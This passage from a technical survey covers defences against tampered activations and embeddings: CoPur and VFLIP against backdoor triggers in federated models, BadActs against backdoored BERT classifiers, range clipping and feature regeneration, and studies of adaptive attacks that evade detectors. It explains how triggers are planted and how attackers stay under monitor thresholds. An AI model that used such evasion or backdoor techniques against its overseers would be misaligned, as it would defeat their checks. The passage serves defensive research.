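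|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6, 3, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| (−3, −6, −3, −6) | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 42 | 540 |
| (−12, −24, −12, −24) | 15 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | 1,350 |

Without squaring, the three honest devices outweigh device 4, and CoPur recovers the correct vector, including the 6 that device 4 should have sent. The result would have been the same if device 4 had sent −24,000.

### When recovery is exact

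Liu and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct vector under certain conditions. Let v be the difference between any two distinct clean vectors and vᵢ the part of v that belongs to device i. Suppose the attacker controls at most q devices, fewer than half of those that send data, and the autoencoder reproduces the correct vector exactly. Recovery is exact if, for every v and every possible set S of q devices,

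Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over devices outside S > Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over devices in S

Whenever a clean vector changes, the values from devices outside S must therefore change more in total than those from devices in S. In the example, raising t by 1 changes the four values by 1, 2, 1 and 2. Any three of these changes add up to at least 4, and the remaining one is at most 2, so the condition holds for one compromised device.

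The proof compares costs. Let S be the compromised devices and eᵢ the false change to device i. The correct vector has a cost of Σ ‖eᵢ‖. Any other point on the surface differs from it by some v, so it is ‖vᵢ‖ away from what each honest device sent and at least ‖eᵢ‖ − ‖vᵢ‖ away from what each compromised device sent. Its total cost is therefore at least

Σ ‖eᵢ‖ + (Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over honest devices − Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over compromised devices)

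The condition makes the part in brackets positive, so every other point costs more than the correct one.

Recovery can fail with only one compromised device if that device has too much influence. Suppose clean vectors have the form (t, t, t, 4t), so the last device's value changes more than the other three combined. If the correct vector is (3, 3, 3, 12) and device 4 sends −24, the received vector is (3, 3, 3, −24). Restoring the correct vector requires a total change of 36, while 27 is enough to reach (−6, −6, −6, −24). CoPur would choose the smaller change, which keeps the false value and alters the three honest ones.

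Recovery can also fail if too many devices are compromised. In the earlier example, where valid vectors have the form (t, 2t, t, 2t), devices 3 and 4 could cooperate so that the fusion centre receives (3, 6, −3, −6) instead of (3, 6, 3, 6). The absolute differences from the received vector sum to 18 for both the correct vector and (−3, −6, −3, −6), so the fusion centre cannot tell from the received values which one is correct.

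The theorem also covers devices that send nothing, in which case both sums include only the devices that sent data. A real autoencoder reproduces clean vectors only approximately, but Liu and colleagues prove that the remaining error is bounded if the honest devices outweigh the compromised ones by a large enough margin.

The number of compromised devices that CoPur can tolerate approaches half only if all devices hold the same information. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* acknowledges that this number is difficult to calculate for most systems, so an operator may not know whether the guarantee applies. The guarantee also covers only the best solution, but the software searches in small steps and might stop at a worse one when the surface is curved.

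### Tests with photographs and sensors

In the first test, four participants held features of the same photographs, two with image features and two with text features. The fusion centre chose among five labels, such as "water" and "person". The fourth participant, which held text features, adjusted its embedding to make the fusion centre choose "grass". The second test used ten groups of sensors from a phone and a watch, one of them compromised, to determine whether the user was sitting.

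| Defence | Accuracy, four participants | Accuracy, ten participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 40.4% |
| Nearest point on the surface | 81.3% | 53.6% |
| CoPur | 83.7% | 79.0% |

With four participants, finding the nearest point worked almost as well as CoPur. The difference was larger when the fourth participant instead reversed the signs of its embedding and multiplied it by ten. Accuracy was then 68.4% without a defence, 64.3% with the nearest point and 82.1% with CoPur. When the first participant sent nothing while the fourth tried to force the label "grass", CoPur's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 71.8%. On the sensor data, CoPur worked well with three compromised groups out of ten but noticeably worse with four.

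On untampered sensor data, accuracy was 85.7% with CoPur and 83.5% without it. However, Liu and colleagues trained the fusion centre's model on the autoencoder's output, so an operator adding CoPur to an existing system would have to retrain that model or give it reconstructed embeddings unlike those it was trained on. Each prediction also took a few seconds on a graphics processor, which is too slow for driving.

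### Predicting each embedding from the others

*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses backdoor attacks in which the participants are separate organisations and some are already malicious during training. A malicious participant adds a pattern, called a trigger, to its embeddings for training records of one class, and the joint model learns to associate the trigger with that class. When the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a record of another class to change the prediction.

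The trigger appears alongside the other participants' genuine embeddings for the target class during training, but alongside their embeddings for a different class during the attack. VFLIP looks for this mismatch with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. Cho and colleagues train it on embeddings from the last round of joint training to predict one participant's embedding both from all the others and from just one other. The joint model's weights stay fixed.

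For each new record, VFLIP takes the following steps:

1. It predicts each participant's embedding separately from each of the others and measures the error.
2. It counts a vote against an embedding for each error above a threshold. The threshold is the participant's average error in training plus 2 or 2.5 standard deviations.
3. It removes any embedding with votes from more than half the total number of participants.
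4. It rebuilds all the embeddings from those that remain and passes the result to the joint model.

Suppose there are four participants, participant 4 is malicious, and the threshold for each is 2. The errors might be as follows.

| Embedding checked | Predicted from 1 | Predicted from 2 | Predicted from 3 | Predicted from 4 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | – | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1 |
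| 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – | 3.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | – | 3 |

VFLIP removes an embedding only if it gets more than two votes, so with four participants, all three others must vote to remove it. Here, VFLIP removes embedding 4 and keeps the rest, even though participant 4 voted to remove each of the honest embeddings. But if participant 3's data were only weakly related to participant 4's and the error were 1.8 instead of 4.5, VFLIP would keep embedding 4.

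With eight participants, removing one takes five votes from the other seven. If three participants are malicious and their embeddings are consistent with one another, all five honest participants must vote against a malicious one to remove it. The three malicious participants cannot remove an honest one on their own.

### How well VFLIP stops backdoors

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP against two backdoor attacks on three image collections, a set of photographs with text, and bank marketing records. They report that it lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. This rate is the share of triggered records that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Their detailed results give slightly different averages but also show a large reduction. The average fell from 79.3% to 7.3% in the 20 tests with one attacker among four participants, and from 99.7% to 8.4% in the ten tests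 with three attackers among eight.

Even when an attack fails, the model may choose a third class that is neither the attacker's target nor the correct answer. Cho and colleagues do not report accuracy on the triggered records after repair, so their results are stronger evidence that the repair stops the attack than that it recovers the correct prediction.

VFLIP lowered accuracy on clean records by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points with four participants and by 2.6 to 3.9 with eight. Part of this loss is unavoidable because VFLIP rebuilds the embeddings of every record, even when it has removed none. This rebuilding also weakens triggers too small for the vote to detect, and VFLIP continued to work against them in tests with a wide range of trigger sizes.

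Cho and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who adds the trigger to some records of other classes in the last training round so that the masked autoencoder learns to treat the trigger as normal in those records. This made the attack slightly more successful against VFLIP. It also made the attack much less successful against an undefended model, because the model associated the trigger less strongly with the target class. The test covers only this way of corrupting VFLIP's training. An attacker could instead adjust an embedding during use to keep the prediction errors below the thresholds.

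### Information that only one participant has

Cross-checking cannot verify information that only one participant holds. Suppose clean vectors in the four-device example have the form (t, 2t, t, 2t + s), where s is a detail between −1 and 1 that only device 4 can measure. If the other devices send 3, 6 and 3, device 4 could honestly send anything from 5 to 7. An attacker who controls device 4 can send whichever of these values best suits the attack, and the complete vector will still lie on the clean surface. CoPur would leave the vector unchanged, because the quantity it minimizes is already zero. The theorem does not cover this case, because two clean vectors can now differ in device 4 alone, which violates its condition.

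The fusion centre's model may be sensitive to such a small range. In *RIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) tested an attacker who starts with the average embedding of the target class and adjusts it until a small trained model confidently assigns it to that class. The result can resemble a genuine embedding. CoPur was vulnerable to this attack in most tests, while a defence that uses VFLIP's predictions and vote resisted it, possibly because it discards a suspect embedding completely before rebuilding it, whereas CoPur looks for a solution close to everything it received. Across tests with a single attacker, the defence raised accuracy by an average factor of 18, which is possible only because accuracy without it was below 6% in at least some tests.

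Tighter thresholds would also reject honest participants, because distinctive but genuine records can produce embeddings outside the range seen in training, as *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) points out. The paper describes a backdoor attack that needs no trigger and reports that monitors based on embedding size cannot reliably stop it on complex datasets.

The more information a participant contributes that the others lack, the less the receiver can verify. If the others could predict a participant's embedding perfectly, it would be easy to check and replace, but it would add nothing to the joint prediction. For cars, this unique information includes objects in the receiver's blind spots. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that places false objects there, where the victim cannot check them. In a typical case, however, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres away,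 so it was less likely to affect driving.

CoPur and VFLIP also require most participants to be honest, but having many participants can give a false sense of safety if one attack can corrupt most of them. The ten sensor groups in CoPur's test came from one phone and one watch, so malicious software with full control of the phone could probably corrupt most of the groups at once. A single flaw could have the same effect in a group of cars or cameras that run the same software.

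With only two participants, such as a bank and a payment provider, a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. The bank could trust its own data and ignore the provider's embedding, but it would lose the information it was paying for. The audits by Huang and colleagues don't need redundancy because they repeat the provider's own calculation.

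## Clipping and regenerating features inside one network

Checksums can restore a wrong value exactly only if the checker has the layer's true input, and CoPur and VFLIP need other participants' embeddings to rebuild a damaged one. A receiver with neither the true input nor other embeddings has only the damaged activations and whatever it recorded beforehand about clean ones. It can estimate the original activations by moving abnormal values back into their usual range, or by passing the damaged activations through a small network trained to undo certain kinds of damage.

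### Limiting each layer to its clean range

Range restriction replaces any activation that lies outside the range seen in clean data. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) uses it in a method called Ranger to protect convolutional networks from brief hardware faults that flip one bit during a calculation.

1. Before the network goes into service, the defender runs about 20% of the training data through it and records the lowest and highest values that leave each nonlinear function.
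2. After each of these functions, the defender adds a step that replaces any value above the maximum with the maximum, and any value below the minimum with the minimum.
3. The defender applies the same limits to any pooling or reshaping step that follows, because such steps cannot produce values outside the range of their input.

The extra limits matter when a fault occurs between two nonlinear functions. Suppose the first function has a limit of 10 and the next a limit of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026. Applying the limit of 10 to pooling as well reduces the value to 10, whereas the next function's check alone would reduce it only to 1,000.

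In six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of random bit flips that caused a misclassification from 14.92% to 0.44%. It did not lower accuracy on fault-free inputs and added about 0.53% to the computation. The tests left out faults in the final layer, where clipping does not help, and used only ten inputs per network, though with thousands of flips each. In a network that steers a car, one fault changed the predicted angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger corrected the angle to 156.91°, which is close enough to drive with.

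### Why clipping misses a small deliberate change

Suppose a layer passes on three activations, a, b and c, which all lie between 0 and 10 for clean inputs. The next layer uses them to calculate two scores, and the higher score determines the answer:

cat = a

dog = 0.2b + 2c

| Case | a | b | c | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4.2 | Cat |
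| Hardware fault in b | 8 | 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 204 | Dog |
| The same fault after clipping | 8 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Cat |
| Deliberate change to c | 8 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10.2 | Dog |
| The same change after clipping | 8 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10.2 | Dog |

Clipping restores the correct answer after the fault, although b is now 10 instead of 1. It does not undo the deliberate change, because 5 is an ordinary value. The attacker needed to add only 3 because they picked the activation with the most influence on the dog score.

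Whether the repair works also depends on which activation the fault hits. If it had hit c, clipping would have left c at 10 and the dog score at 20.2, and the answer would still have been wrong. Decisions in large networks usually depend on many activations, so one value stuck at its limit does less harm, but an attacker can look for the exceptions. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that adding Ranger's limits to six image networks left the success rate of deliberate bit flips unchanged.

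### Limits for language models and for memory

Recording the ranges took about an hour for the largest network in Ranger's tests. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured 4.7 to 217.5 hours for language models on a high-end GPU, and the training data may not be available. In a small test with 50 questions and no faults, limits taken from another dataset reduced the share of correct answers by 1.09% to 1.81%. A single flipped bit typically spoils 0.92% to 3.03% of answers in an unprotected model. Since faults are rare and the limits apply to every answer, badly chosen limits could easily cause more errors than they prevent.

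FT2 takes its limits from each request. It records the range of activations while the model generates the first token, scales that range, and applies it to all later tokens. This works because the input for the first token is also part of the input for every later one. FT2 clips extreme values to the limit. Some other methods set them to zero, but that would also discard genuine information, because language models have some very large activations even when nothing is wrong.

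FT2 also protects different layers than Ranger does. It focuses on layers whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without passing through a scaling step or a nonlinear function first, either of which could shrink an extreme value. Across seven models and three datasets, FT2 prevented 92.92% of the wrong answers that faults would otherwise have caused and added 3.42% to the running time. When Sun and colleagues flipped high-impact bits in Llama 2 7B as it solved school maths problems, 1.25% of answers were wrong with the best earlier method and 0.19% with FT2.

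An attacker who tampers with activations during the first token could widen the limits for the rest of the answer. Sun and colleagues argue that faults during the first token have little effect. That may be true of random faults, but an attacker can deliberately target that token.

Ranger and FT2 compare a value with what is normal for its layer. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, instead compare each value with its own earlier range, to protect it from errors in a GPU's memory. When the processor stores a value, the memory hardware works out which of several ranges it belongs to and saves a compact code from which it can recover that range. If the value has moved to another range by the time the processor reads it, the hardware replaces it with a representative of the original range. One of their example maps has these ranges:

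| Original value | Replacement after an error |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

With this map, RangeGuard would undo the deliberate change from 2 to 5 in the cat-and-dog example if it happened in memory, because the two values are in different ranges. But by design it would allow a change from 2 to 3.95, which stays within one range and raises the dog score to 8.1, just enough to change the answer. RangeGuard also cannot help if a compromised device calculates a false value and then stores it normally, because the saved code will match the false value.

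RangeGuard works well against the random errors it is designed for. It kept the language model Llama-3.2-1B working when one bit in a million flipped, whereas the unprotected model did no better than guessing in most test runs when one bit in a billion flipped. RangeGuard's codes fit into memory that GPUs already reserve for error correction.

### Giving every neuron its own interval

A single limit for a whole layer is loose for most of its neurons. A neuron that rarely exceeds 1 can rise to 9 unnoticed if another neuron in the layer often reaches 10. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each neuron its own activation interval and makes the intervals as narrow as possible.

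BadActs protects a text classifier that came with a backdoor the defender doesn't know about. The trigger might be a rare word. Because the backdoor is in the weights, recomputing a layer would reproduce the wrong result. The defender needs a small set of clean texts but no examples of the trigger.

The intervals come from a search that minimises

(average squared change in the class scores on clean texts) + λ × (width of the intervals)

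where λ sets how strongly the search favours narrow intervals. During use, BadActs moves any activation outside its interval to the nearest end. In the cat-and-dog example, if c normally lies between 1 and 3, its interval would cut the attacker's 5 to 3. The dog score would fall to 6.2, and the answer would be "cat" again. An attacker could still succeed by moving several neurons a little within their intervals.

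Narrow intervals also distort some clean texts, so BadActs first selects which texts to repair. For each neuron, it records the mean and standard deviation on clean texts. It then calculates what share of a new text's activations lie within three standard deviations of their means, and repairs the text if this share is below a threshold. Yi and colleagues set the threshold so that 20% of clean texts fall below it. This false-positive rate would be far too high for a monitor that rejects inputs, but BadActs only clips some activations in the texts it flags.

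In tests on the language model BERT with four datasets and four kinds of trigger, the BadActs detector had an average AUROC of 0.958. The next table shows average accuracy after repair at different thresholds.

| Clean texts sent for repair | Accuracy on clean texts | Accuracy on texts with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.33% | 70.50% |
| 20% | 93.10% | 73.71% |
| 40% | 92.63% | 74.94% |
| All, without a detector | 90.71% | 75.28% |

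At the 20% setting, the detector raised accuracy by 2.39 percentage points on clean texts and lowered it by 1.57 on texts with a trigger, which is worthwhile if triggers are rare. The attack still succeeded in 23.90% of cases. The best earlier method, which deletes suspicious words, reached only 28.42% accuracy on texts with a trigger.

Accuracy after repair varied widely by trigger. When the trigger was a rare word or a fixed sentence, it averaged 85.6%, compared with 92.3% for a model without a backdoor on the same texts. When the trigger was a biblical style or a particular sentence structure, it averaged 61.8%, compared with 77.9% for the model without a backdoor. Rewriting a text in another style makes it harder for even that model to classify, but this explains only part of the drop in accuracy after repair.

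### Regenerating the most vulnerable feature maps

A trained module can use the surrounding activations to estimate what a value should have been, whereas clipping can only move the value to the edge of an interval. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2020) built such modules to counter universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make a network misclassify most images to which an attacker adds them.

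They regenerate only the maps that the pattern is likely to disturb most. To find them, they use a limit on how much a filter can amplify a change in its input:

largest change in the map ≤ (sum of the filter's absolute weights) × (largest change in the input)

A filter with weights of 2, −3 and 1 has absolute weights that add up to 6. If no input value changes by more than 0.5, the filter's output can change by at most 3, which happens when the three inputs change by 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Under the same limit, the output of a filter with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 can change by at most 0.2. The defender can therefore rank filters by their maximum output change from the weights alone, without running an attack.

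Borkar and colleagues tested how much the top-ranked half of the maps matters by removing the disturbance from them in the first layer of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. Accuracy on perturbed images rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean images. The test used the true clean maps, which a defender would not have.

In the actual defence, a small unit of four convolutional layers receives the most vulnerable half of a layer's feature maps and produces replacements. The other half passes through unchanged. The defender adds one unit to each of at most six layers and trains the units on clean and perturbed images, with the protected model's weights frozen. The training examples include 2,000 synthetic perturbations, made by mixing 25 real ones. The units process every image, so the defence needs no monitor.

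The table shows accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations designed for each undefended network.

| Network | Clean images | Perturbed, no defence | Perturbed, with regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% |

These perturbations came from the same method as the training examples. For other attacks, Borkar and colleagues report "restoration accuracy", the accuracy on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images divided by the accuracy on clean images alone. This measure makes any defence look better than it is, because half the mix is clean. Against one unfamiliar attack on CaffeNet, restoration accuracy rose from 67.0% without a defence to 84.0% with regeneration. If the units hardly affect clean images, accuracy on the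 perturbed images rose from about 19% to about 38%. The units transfer to new attacks, but much less completely than a reader might conclude from the 84% figure.

### Learning to undo a perturbation from a few images

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, train a repair module on as few as one to eight images, whereas Borkar and colleagues needed the whole ImageNet training set. Their system inspects photographs of manufactured goods for defects. DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model whose weights stay fixed, divides each photograph into about a thousand patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The system compares these patches with those from a few photographs of flawless products and reports a defect if some patches have no close match. An attacker alters the photograph slightly to make the system report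 defects in flawless products and miss them in defective ones.

The repair module, FeaturePurifier, is a small network h that adds a correction to each patch's features. Let p be the features of a clean patch and p̃ those of the same patch after the photograph has changed. Training minimises

average of ‖h(p̃) − p‖² + average of ‖h(p) − p‖²

The first term trains the module to turn perturbed features back into clean ones, and the second trains it to leave clean features unchanged. The module's correction is zero before training, so at first it doesn't alter any features. For each clean photograph, the training set includes four copies with random noise and one attacked copy.

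Khan and Krawczyk combine the module with PatchShift, which analyses several slightly shifted copies of the photograph and takes the median result for each patch. The table gives results on the MVTec-AD and VisA collections with four flawless photographs per product. Localisation measures how well the marked areas overlap the real defects.

| Situation | AUROC, MVTec-AD | AUROC, VisA | Localisation, MVTec-AD | Localisation, VisA |
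|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.975 | 0.912 | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Attack, no defence | 0.258 | 0.249 | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Attack, FeaturePurifier | 0.784 | 0.625 | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Attack, both | 0.762 | 0.618 | 64.4% | 72.1% |

Without a defence, the attack usually made defective products look less suspicious than flawless ones. FeaturePurifier alone gave the best AUROC, and adding PatchShift improved localisation. On VisA, though, 0.625 is not far above guessing. PatchShift also needs the photograph, so a server that receives only activations could use only FeaturePurifier.

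The module seems to have rarely "repaired" real defects, even though it was trained only on flawless products. With both defences running and no attack, the AUROC was 0.977 on MVTec-AD and 0.895 on VisA.

The deliberate attacks on BadActs, the regeneration units and FeaturePurifier all entered through the input. These repairs would not help if an attacker between two devices replayed genuine activations from another image. BadActs would have nothing to clip, and FeaturePurifier is trained to leave clean features unchanged.

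### Modules that also need adversarial training

Some similar modules do not work with a fixed network. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) uses one small network to separate activations that support the correct class from those that mislead the model, and another to adjust the misleading ones. It trains both together with the entire classifier on attacked images. The module improved accuracy under attack by up to 8.57% compared with adversarial training alone. *FGAA* (Kuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts individual activations and also relies on adversarial training.

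*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents A3, a module that reduces activations by learned amounts and adds 0.4% to the computation of the classifier ResNet-18. The researchers measured how much of the benefit comes from the module itself in tests on CIFAR-10.

| ResNet-18 with adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
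|---|---|
| Without A3 | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module switched on | 47.28% |

Most of the improvement remained when Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off, so that part came from the change in the network's weights. A defender who attached A3 to an existing network without retraining it could not expect the same benefit.

### Restoring the features or only the right label

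A repair restores the features if it brings the activations close to those the clean input would have produced. It restores the label if the network gives the right answer, whatever the activations are. In the cat-and-dog example, clipping restored the label but left b at 10 instead of 1.

The label may be all that matters for a classifier that gives one answer and then discards its activations. But if a second part of the network used b to estimate the animal's size, that estimate would still be wrong. The same problem arises when a language model stores keys and values for later tokens, or when a car combines a repaired map with maps from other cars.

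The methods differ in what they aim to restore, and the studies mostly measured the final output.

| Method | What the repair aims for | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Values within the layer's clean range | Correct labels and steering angles |
| FT2 | Values within the range seen at the first token | Whether the generated answer was correct |
| RangeGuard | A value in the same range as the original | Accuracy of the model's answers |
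| BadActs | Values within each neuron's interval, with clean predictions preserved | Correct labels |
| Selective feature regeneration | The right label | Correct labels, with pictures of some repaired maps |
| FeaturePurifier | The clean features | Detection and localisation of defects |

Borkar and colleagues write that regenerated features should be approximately equal to clean ones, by which they mean that both give the same classification accuracy. Their training rewards only correct labels, so the units can produce quite different features that still lead to the correct label. The repaired maps look much like the clean ones in the pictures, which is encouraging, but pictures don't measure how close the features are.

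FeaturePurifier is trained to bring features close to their clean values. The defect scores are indirect evidence that it succeeds, because they depend on distances between features, but a score can improve while individual features remain far from their correct values. It is also unclear how close SHEATH's predicted feature maps are to the clean ones, because Asif and colleagues trained the recovery module to reproduce feature maps but judged the repair by classification accuracy. An operator who needs accurate features would have to record clean activations at the split point, damage and repair them, and measure how far the repaired activations are from the clean ones.

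## How far detection holds against an attacker who knows the monitor

Most of the monitors and repairs described so far worked against fixed attacks, which aim only to fool the protected model. A real attacker may also know about the monitor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using whatever they know about it. The attack has to respect only the limits set in advance, such as a maximum size for the change.

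Suppose 1,000 changes to an image would each cause a wrong answer, and the monitor flags 990 of them. An attack that picks one at random has a 99% chance of being flagged. An adaptive attacker, who knows the monitor, can look for one of the other ten. The detection rate against a fixed attack measures the share of that attack's changes that the monitor flags. An adaptive attacker's success depends on whether any harmful change goes unflagged and how hard it is to find.

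### Re-examinations in 2017 and 2020

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of doctored images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type it is and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters too.

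None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew exactly how they worked. Five made the network no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Six were much less effective than previously believed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use.

Detectors that did well against attackers who did not know about them (zero-knowledge attacks) did poorly against attackers who knew exactly how they worked (perfect-knowledge attacks). Two of the detectors used a neural network to recognise attacked digits and caught about 98% of zero-knowledge attacks. Perfect-knowledge attacks succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. The most effective detector measured how much the network's output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. It caught 95% of zero-knowledge attacks on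 CIFAR-10, but perfect-knowledge attacks succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 they needed changes about five times as large, which were still too small for people to see.

Carlini and Wagner's first perfect-knowledge attack on that detector had mostly failed, and the detector still flagged 60% of the attacked images. If they had stopped there, it would have seemed fairly robust. A detector can therefore do well in an adaptive test just because the attack was weak.

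*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences, and it set out guidelines for better tests. Almost no defences were tested adaptively in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, not all of them detectors. Its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, and most of the defences gave no more protection than a baseline model.

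Almost all of the papers that proposed the thirteen defences included adaptive tests, but many reused attacks designed for an earlier defence. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers have to design the attack for each defence and cannot automate the process.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors also do much worse against adaptive attacks, although some remain partly effective. In tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, U-CAN's average F1-score fell from 90.1% on fixed attacks to 70.0% on adaptive ones. The other detectors they tested this way averaged between 55% and 71%. The best of these averages are only slightly above the 66.7% that a monitor would score by flagging every image when half are attacked. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the combined test from *A Few Large Shifts* had a robust accuracy of 75.4% against small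 adaptive changes and 33.7% against changes about three times as large.

Wan and Yang report that VoteAlign detected between 99.48% and 100% of attacks in five settings. They used the same attacked images for all eight detectors in their comparison, so the attacks were not designed to evade VoteAlign specifically. These rates are impressive for fixed attacks, but they do not measure how well VoteAlign would detect attacks adapted to evade it.

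The detector by Kaul and colleagues relies on a secret key. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 65.31% when the attacker knew three quarters of the key and 55.17% when the attacker knew all of it, which Kaul and colleagues describe as near chance. An operator using such a detector would have to protect the key as carefully as a password.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector to resist adaptive attacks. The detector, called the verifier, is a second classifier that starts as a copy of the protected model. During training, the verifier learns to correctly classify images altered to fool both classifiers, while the protected model's weights stay fixed. In use, the protected model predicts a class, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability.

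The table shows detection rates under adaptive attacks. In the middle three columns, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. In the last column, the attacker was limited by the overall size of the change, measured as a straight-line distance. The baseline is a simplified Mahalanobis monitor that does not account for how activations vary together.

| Dataset | Verifier, 1% false positives | Verifier, 5% false positives | Mahalanobis, 5% false positives | Verifier, overall limit, 5% false positives |
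|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.8% | 41.7% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 29.0% | 46.9% | 0.2% | 62.0% |

The verifier detected attacks much better than the Mahalanobis monitor but still missed more than half of them. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC of about 0.01, which means it rated nearly every attacked image as more normal than a clean one. Monitors based on the classifier's confidence did about as badly. Most of the verifier's advantage came from training on adaptive attacks, without which its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

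The verifier's protection did not extend reliably to attacks limited by the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value. One reason may be that the overall limit allowed larger changes on some datasets. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an overall change of about 1.7, while the overall limit was 3.0. For an STL-10 photograph at its original size, the same change to every value gives an overall change of about 5.2, so the overall limit may have been stricter there.

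### Turning a detector into a classifier

These failures could be due to poor designs that later researchers will improve, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt very strong claims about detection. Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier, although that classifier may be far too slow to use.

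In the proof, "detector" means the whole system, which either assigns an image a class or rejects it. Let x be a clean image and ε the largest change the attacker may make. The detector is robust on x if it classifies x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects the image. A system that rejects every image is not robust, because it also rejects x.

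The new classifier has to give an answer every time. It handles a received image z as follows:

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier gives the same answer.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within distance ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's class.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The classifier searches the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. All of these images are within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. Because the detector is robust on x, every image within that distance is either classified correctly or rejected, so any accepted image the search finds has the correct class. The search always finds at least one, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. The classifier is therefore correct for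 every change of up to ε/2.

Suppose inputs lie on a number line, the clean input is 0, the correct output is "cat", and ε is 4. The detector outputs "cat" between −0.5 and 0.5, rejects everything else up to a distance of 4, and outputs "dog" from 4.5 upwards. The classifier searches within ε/2 of the input it receives. If the attacker moves the input to 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4, finds accepted values only between 0 and 0.5, and outputs "cat". If the attacker moves it to 3, the classifier searches from 1 to 5 and finds only "dog". The classifier's guarantee therefore covers only half the detector's distance.

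Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the valid message closest to the one received.

The classifier is slow because of the search. If the attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 4/255, each value has up to nine possible settings, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. For a deep network, nobody knows a shortcut that is certain to find an accepted image.

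Tramèr also proves the reverse. A defender with a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can build a slow detector that is robust within ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. This detector also rejects the clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

### What a strong detection result implies

A classifier this slow has no practical use, but it would still be a major result if it were far more accurate than the best known classifiers. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, only more computation at inference, and researchers do not know how to use extra inference computation to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images, which suggests that the main obstacle is performance on new images and that extra data would help more than extra computation.

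To compare published detectors with classifiers, Tramèr adds up the ways in which a detector can fail:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate + error rate on clean images)

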